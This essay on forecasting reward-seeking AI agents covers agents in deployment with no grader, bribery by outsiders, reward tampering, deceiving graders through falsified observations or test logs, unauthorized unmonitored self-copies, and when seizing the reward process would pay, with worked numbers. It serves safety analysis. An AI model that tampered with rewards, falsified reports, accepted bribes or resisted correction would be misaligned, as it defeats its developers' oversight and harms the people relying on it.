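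This advantage is greatest when the agent knows its grader well, perhaps from long training against it. If the agent has never encountered the grader, the analyst can learn correctly what the grader rewards and still make the wrong forecast. Querying the real ExploitGym scorer would have shown that the flag alone was enough, but the agents believed otherwise. To discover that belief, the analyst would have had to question the agents, just as they would to discover an unknown goal.

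## When no reward is expected, or the agent could control it

Suppose the company finishes training the date-converting agent and installs it on a customer's computer. No script scores its work there, and nothing it does will change its weights. An analyst can't predict what it will do by looking for the action with the highest expected reward, because a converter, a table of twenty answers and an empty file all earn no reward. The analyst can still predict what the agent that learned to run right in CoinRun will do, because it can run right even in a level that nobody scores.

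Deployment doesn't always remove the target. OpenAI counts a monitor that watches a deployed model as a kind of grader, so an agent that wants to please graders may try to satisfy the monitor, and the analyst can study what the monitor flags. Redwood Research also thinks companies are reasonably likely to train models on their everyday work, in which case the usual forecast applies. The difficulty is with an agent that has good evidence that nobody is scoring it. Redwood's essays suggest three things it might do:

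| Response to the lack of reward | What the analyst can forecast |
|---|---|
| It acts as if it were still in training | Whatever a similar training task would have rewarded |
| It gives its other motives more weight | Depends on those motives and on how sure it is that it is deployed |
| It reflects and adopts a different goal | Very little |

### Acting as if still in training

An agent that responds in the first way does what would score best if this were training, however strong the evidence that it isn't. It would have learned from past training what a disguised training task might look like. An analyst can predict its behavior by finding the training environment most like the current job and working out what scored best there. If the training tasks used secret tests, the agent will probably write a real converter for the customer. If they used only visible tests, and the customer's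 folder contains some, it may write a table.

In an essay for Redwood Research, Mallen argues that we should expect this because an agent in training can't be certain that it is in training. If it slacks off whenever it thinks it has been deployed, it will sometimes be wrong and lose reward. An agent that always assumes it is in training never makes this mistake, so training should favor it.

Mallen doubts that the pressure is strong, and a small calculation shows why. Let p be the probability the agent gives to being in training. An agent that takes this probability into account values an action a at

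U(a) = p · R(a) + V(a)

where R(a) is the reward it would expect in training and V(a) is what its other motives make the action worth. Suppose a shortcut would earn 0.3 more reward than honest work, but the agent's wish to help the customer makes honest work worth 0.06 more. It takes the shortcut if p is above 0.2. An agent that always assumes it is in training behaves as if p were 1 and takes the shortcut every time.

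If p never falls below 0.5 during training, both agents always take the shortcut, and training can't favor either. They behave differently only when p is low, perhaps on a customer's computer full of private files, where p might be 0.05. If the agent that weighs the odds puts p below 0.2 by mistake in one training task out of a hundred, it loses only 0.003 per task on average. Training may not remove such a small disadvantage.

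So the analyst needs to know how strongly an agent ever believed during training that it had been deployed. o3 increasingly remarked that its alignment was being tested, which suggests that some models suspect a test much of the time. If that suspicion carries over to deployment, the two agents will behave alike there too. In the example, even a one-in-four chance of being in training is enough for the agent to take the shortcut.

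This argument has not yet been tested directly. One question Redwood Research wants researchers to study is how reward-seeking models respond to strong evidence that they are not in training. The researchers who developed the contrastive-belief method raise a related worry in *11 open empirical problems in reward seeking*. A model might behave in an aligned way because it has learned that its grader rewards this, then behave differently where there is no clear grader. Or it might learn that graders check for honesty on one kind of task and for results on another. Training it to be honest on the first kind would then be little help in predicting its behavior on the second.

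### Falling back on other motives

The analyst needs to know V to forecast an agent that weighs the odds, but the training record may contain little evidence of it. While p is high, the desire for reward determines almost every choice that affects reward, whatever else the agent cares about. The analyst can look for evidence of V in choices between options that earn equal reward, or use the methods for finding an unknown goal, which often fail.

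The agent's other motives could make its behavior better or worse. Redwood Research suggests that a slightly virtuous agent might do better safety research once it believes it is outside training and safe from modification, because it no longer cares mainly about how the work scores. An agent with a slight desire for long-term power might undermine its developers in the same situation.

A desire for power could affect the behavior of even an agent that always assumes it is in training. Suppose the agent can weaken a security setting with little risk that anyone will notice before its reward arrives. This would barely lower its expected reward, so even a weak desire for long-term power could lead the agent to do it. An analyst who concludes that an agent is mostly a reward-seeker hasn't ruled this out.

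### Reflecting on what to want

An agent might also notice that its goal no longer makes sense. Redwood Research imagines a deployed agent that sees how its own work has transformed its surroundings and knows that its developers don't train deployed models. Wanting a high reward served it well throughout training, but now it has no reward to increase. If the agent cares about the consequences of its actions, it may recognize that much of what happens next depends on what it decides to want, and start thinking about what that should be.

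Mallen gives two reasons to expect other motives to win out over the desire for reward. An agent with a long-term goal has a reason to keep itself and its other copies pursuing that goal, while an agent that wants reward now has much less reason to preserve that desire. The concept of reward also applies poorly to many situations a powerful agent might face, such as having full control of its own reward process. But Mallen notes that changing an agent's motives can have short-term consequences, so an agent with short-term motives may also have a reason to influence the change.

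The risk may be greatest if an agent starts an unauthorized, unmonitored copy of itself on the company's computers. The copy can think for a long time, and from the start its developers would stop it if they found out. Mallen expects such a copy to be worryingly likely to turn against its developers. But reward-seeking makes even this less certain. A copy that believes nobody is watching probably also believes that nobody will reward it, so it's unclear why it would help the agent that started it.

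The new goal might then spread through shared notes or messages. Redwood's example of this kind of spread is a period when the chatbot Grok often called itself "Mecha-Hitler" on X. That shows that an odd trait can spread in deployment, but not that a reward-seeking agent will arrive at a new goal by reflecting. Mallen describes the wider analysis as speculative. A measurement of the agent's motive made before release may go out of date, so someone has to repeat it during deployment.

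### Promises of reward from outsiders

An agent that still wants reward in deployment may look for it elsewhere. *The case for satiating cheaply satisfied AI preferences* compares such an agent to a hungry dog. The dog obeys its trainer when obedience is the best way to get food, but is much less inclined to help if the trainer can't see it or there is spilled food nearby.

Suppose an outsider asks the date-converting agent to leave a security flaw in its code, and promises a reward of 1 once the flaw has given the outsider control of the company's systems. The agent expects 0.6 from its developers for honest work. If it adds the flaw, there is a 10% chance that they will notice and give it nothing. Let e be the probability, by the agent's estimate, that the outsider will be able to pay and will do so. The agent adds the flaw if

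0.9 × 0.6 + e > 0.6

or when e is above 0.06. If it expects no reward from its developers at all, any e above zero is enough, unless its other motives hold it back. An agent that acts as if it were still in training would be harder to bribe, because it would still give weight to the grader it imagines.

The outsider could be a person or another AI system. Redwood Research is particularly concerned about a single ambitious copy of a model that promises reward to many copies that want only reward. Those copies may believe the promise if the ambitious copy looks able to take control, since it would then need almost no resources to reward them.

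Mallen thinks it plausible, though quite uncertain, that an agent could respond to an incentive without receiving any message. Whoever ends up in power might search old records and reward the actions that helped them. An agent that expects this has a reason to help the likely winner now, if it counts a reward assigned years later as reward for its present action. The agent might also suspect that it is in a simulation the eventual winner created to reward obedience. An agent that has spent its training guessing who is grading it may take this possibility more seriously than a person would.

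If outside incentives work on the agent, the company's reward function is no longer enough to predict its behavior. The analyst also has to forecast who will control the agent's reward, whom the agent expects to control it, and what behavior those people or systems will reward. These forecasts depend as much on politics and computer security as on training.

Developers could try to make an agent respond only to the incentives they set. One proposal is to train copies of the agent in situations that look identical but have reward functions designed by different people, then deploy only the copy trained on the developers' rewards. Redwood Research also suggests checking the agent's reasoning for thoughts about other people's incentives, and recommends experiments on how easily outsiders could sway reward-seekers. Until someone runs those experiments, the analyst has little basis for choosing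 a value of e.

### Changing the rule that assigns the reward

An agent that can control its own reward might not need anyone to promise it one. An appendix to Cotra's essay on Cold Takes describes how the fictional model Alex receives reward through specific operations on Magma's servers. Those operations are likely to have security weaknesses that Alex could exploit, so it may be able to get a high score without relying on the people who score its work.

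*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) explains when an agent has a reason to take such a route. It uses a causal influence diagram, in which arrows show what can affect what. An agent can have a reason to influence something in order to get reward only if a chain of arrows leads from one of its actions, through that thing, to the reward. For the date-converting agent, one chain runs from writing code, through the finished program, to the reward, and another runs from editing the tests, through the changed tests, to the reward. Developers want the agent's actions to affect the reward only through the program.

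Without a chain, the agent has no such reason, but it may also lack one when a chain exists. For example, if the tests already accept everything, the agent gains nothing by editing them.

Everitt and colleagues illustrate the problem with a small grid in which an agent pushes rocks and diamonds into a goal area. Its reward at each step is

Rₜ = Θ_diamond · (diamonds in the goal) + Θ_rock · (rocks in the goal)

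Each Θ is a setting, either +1 or −1, that the agent can flip by standing on a particular square. The designers want diamonds, but the settings mistakenly reward rocks at first. If the agent visits a square that represents the user, the user corrects the settings.

Suppose there is one diamond and two rocks. An agent that visits the user and then does the intended task can eventually get a reward of 1 per step. If it avoids the user and collects the rocks, it can get 2. If it sets both Θs to +1 and collects everything, it can get 3. An ordinary reward-maximizing agent that finds the best plan will therefore change the Θs.

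Other agents start with the same settings and behave differently, because they evaluate the future differently:

| What the agent maximizes | What it does about the user | What it does about the settings |
|---|---|---|
| Reward under whatever settings apply when the reward arrives | Prevents the correction from lasting | Sets both to +1 |
| Reward under today's settings, taking into account that new settings would change its later choices | Avoids the user | Leaves them alone |
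| Reward under today's settings, ignoring the effect of new settings on its later choices | Neither seeks nor avoids the user | Leaves them alone |
| What the user really wants, which it has to learn | Visits the user as soon as possible | Does not try to alter them for reward |

An analyst who knew the reward function and every rule of the grid still couldn't tell which row to expect without knowing how the agent evaluates its plans. The difference can be written as a choice between two sums:

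Σₜ R(Sₜ; Θₜ) or Σₜ R(Sₜ; Θₖ)

Sₜ is the state of the grid at step t, and k is the step at which the agent decides. In the first sum, the agent scores each future step by the settings in place at that step, so changing the settings can raise the total. In the second, it scores every future step by its current settings. Changing them won't directly raise the total, but if the agent foresees that new settings would lead it to collect diamonds instead of rocks, it has a reason to protect the old ones. Turner's trash-collecting robot leaves its reward button alone for a similar reason.

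Everitt and colleagues offer the last three designs as ways to avoid tampering, but their proofs depend on assumptions that can fail. For example, they assume that nobody else reacts to the agent's reward function. If others could see it, the agent might change it to persuade them that it will cooperate. They also assume that the reward function contains no information about how the world works. Otherwise, the agent might change it to learn something from the user's reaction. And an agent that wants to learn what the user wants might, for instance, forcefully interrogate the user.

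### Deceiving the grader about what happened

An agent can also leave the rule alone and feed it false information. Everitt and colleagues imagine a self-driving car that finds a bug in its GPS receiver, uses it to appear to be at its destination, and stops driving. In another version of their grid, the agent sees only four squares and can stick pictures of diamonds over its view. It gets the most reward by covering all four squares with false diamonds and then going to the goal area.

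Tampering with the grader's observations has a drawback if the agent and the grader share a camera, because the agent loses its own view too. If they observe the world separately, the agent avoids this drawback and has more reason to tamper. For example, a coding agent has more reason to falsify a test log if it can keep an accurate record for itself.

One proposed remedy is to base the reward on what the agent believes about the world instead of on what the camera shows. An agent that knows it has put up a fake diamond would then get no reward for it. But the grader would have to interpret the agent's beliefs correctly, or the agent could get reward by forming beliefs that the grader misreads. If the agent is a large neural network, this grader would also be hard for developers to check.

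The analysis covers agents that learn while they act. It describes what would earn more reward, but not how capable an agent must be to discover it. Everitt and colleagues left the work of turning their designs into practical algorithms and testing them to later research. Their results are best read as a guide to which incentives exist under stated assumptions, and they don't estimate how often trained agents act on those incentives.

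### Would an advanced agent intervene?

In *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward*, Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022) make a stronger claim about an idealized agent that has to learn its goal from what it observes. Developers send the agent a high reward to indicate that something in the world is satisfactory. But the agent may conclude that the sending of the reward itself satisfied them, and nothing it observes can refute this.

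For the date-converting agent, a reward of 1 could mean that the dates are right or that the log contains a 1. Both explanations fit every training task in which the log was accurate. The agent could test them by writing a 1 into the log after getting the dates wrong. It reads its reward from the log, so it will observe a reward of 1, which supports the explanation that only the log matters. It then has a reason to take control of the log and keep people from correcting it.

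The step from the idealized agent to a real one requires six assumptions, and each could fail:

| Assumption about the agent | Where it might fail |
|---|---|
| It forms theories about its surroundings at least as well as a person | It never considers where its reward comes from |
| It plans rationally, including about what is worth finding out | It closely imitates people or avoids unfamiliar risks |
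| It doesn't start with a strong bias towards the intended goal | It has only ever encountered a narrow world, such as a chessboard |
| It can test the two explanations cheaply | It cares only about a short period, so an experiment uses up much of it |
| Some way to intervene exists among its many options | Developers physically isolate it, and the people it deals with, for the whole episode |
| It can outwit the people trying to stop it | It isn't capable enough |

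The assumption about bias seems especially doubtful for language models. They learn from human writing before reinforcement learning begins, so they may strongly favor the explanation that a programmer wants correct dates. But they also read about how reward works, which could make the other explanation easy to think of. An analyst can't tell from the argument which influence will be stronger.

Turner's objection also applies. An agent may understand that seizing the log would bring reward and still not want to, just as a monk may believe that a drug would feel wonderful and decline to take it. The usual reply is that some tasks can't be done well without pursuing reward. An agent with fifty attempts at an unfamiliar video game has to treat the score as evidence of what counts as success, work out what raises it, and do that. The forecast is the same whether the agent does this because it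 values reward or because it likes winning.

This reply works for forecasting how the agent plays. It is less persuasive about tampering, because an agent that likes winning may not care about a score it typed in itself. To forecast that an agent will overwrite the score, the analyst needs evidence about whether it wants to win or wants a high score.

Tampering also wouldn't prove that the agent wanted reward. An agent that cares about trash might seize its reward button so that nobody could use the button to change its goal. Both this agent and a reward-seeker would resist their developers, but only the reward-seeker would have a reason to set the reward to its maximum.

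### When taking control would pay

Suppose an agent expects to work on N tasks in one episode, earning an average reward of h per task if it leaves its developers in charge. Preparing to seize the reward process takes the first five tasks and earns nothing. If the attempt succeeds, with probability q, the agent earns 1 on every remaining task. If it fails, it earns nothing more. The attempt is worth more than honest work when

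q > hN / (N − 5)

| Tasks in the episode | Needed chance of success if h is 0.60 | Needed chance of success if h is 0.98 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | Never worthwhile | Never worthwhile |
| 100 | 0.63 | Never worthwhile |
| 1,000 | 0.60 | 0.985 |

The right-hand column shows why giving such an agent nearly everything it wants might help, but the agent has to believe that the rewards will continue. If it thinks there is only a 70% chance that its developers will keep giving it a reward of 0.98 per task, and otherwise expects nothing, its expected reward falls to 0.686 per task. Over 1,000 tasks, it would then attempt to take control if it thought it had a 69% chance of success. Redwood Research makes the same argument without numbers. Mallen is somewhat skeptical that a modest desire for reward would drive an agent to take over the world, but thinks force might still look more reliable to the agent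 than trusting unpredictable people in a chaotic time.

Experiments provide good evidence of tampering on a small scale. The model that Wong and colleagues trained learned to replace its tests, and Redwood's hacking models learned to edit theirs. In both cases, the agents changed files within their own tasks. The forecast that a more capable agent would seize the servers that update its weights is an extrapolation from these results, supported by the arguments of Cotra, Everitt and Cohen.

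If the analyst is confident that an agent wants the final number, can carry out long plans and expects to succeed, the forecast that it will try to control that number is strong but vague. The agent might steal a password, exploit a bug, persuade an employee, or slip a change into training code that it was asked to maintain. To predict the method, the analyst would have to find the weakness before the agent did, and the agents that attacked Hugging Face chose a target that nobody could have inferred from their scorer. Developers who act on the forecast therefore have to protect the whole reward process.
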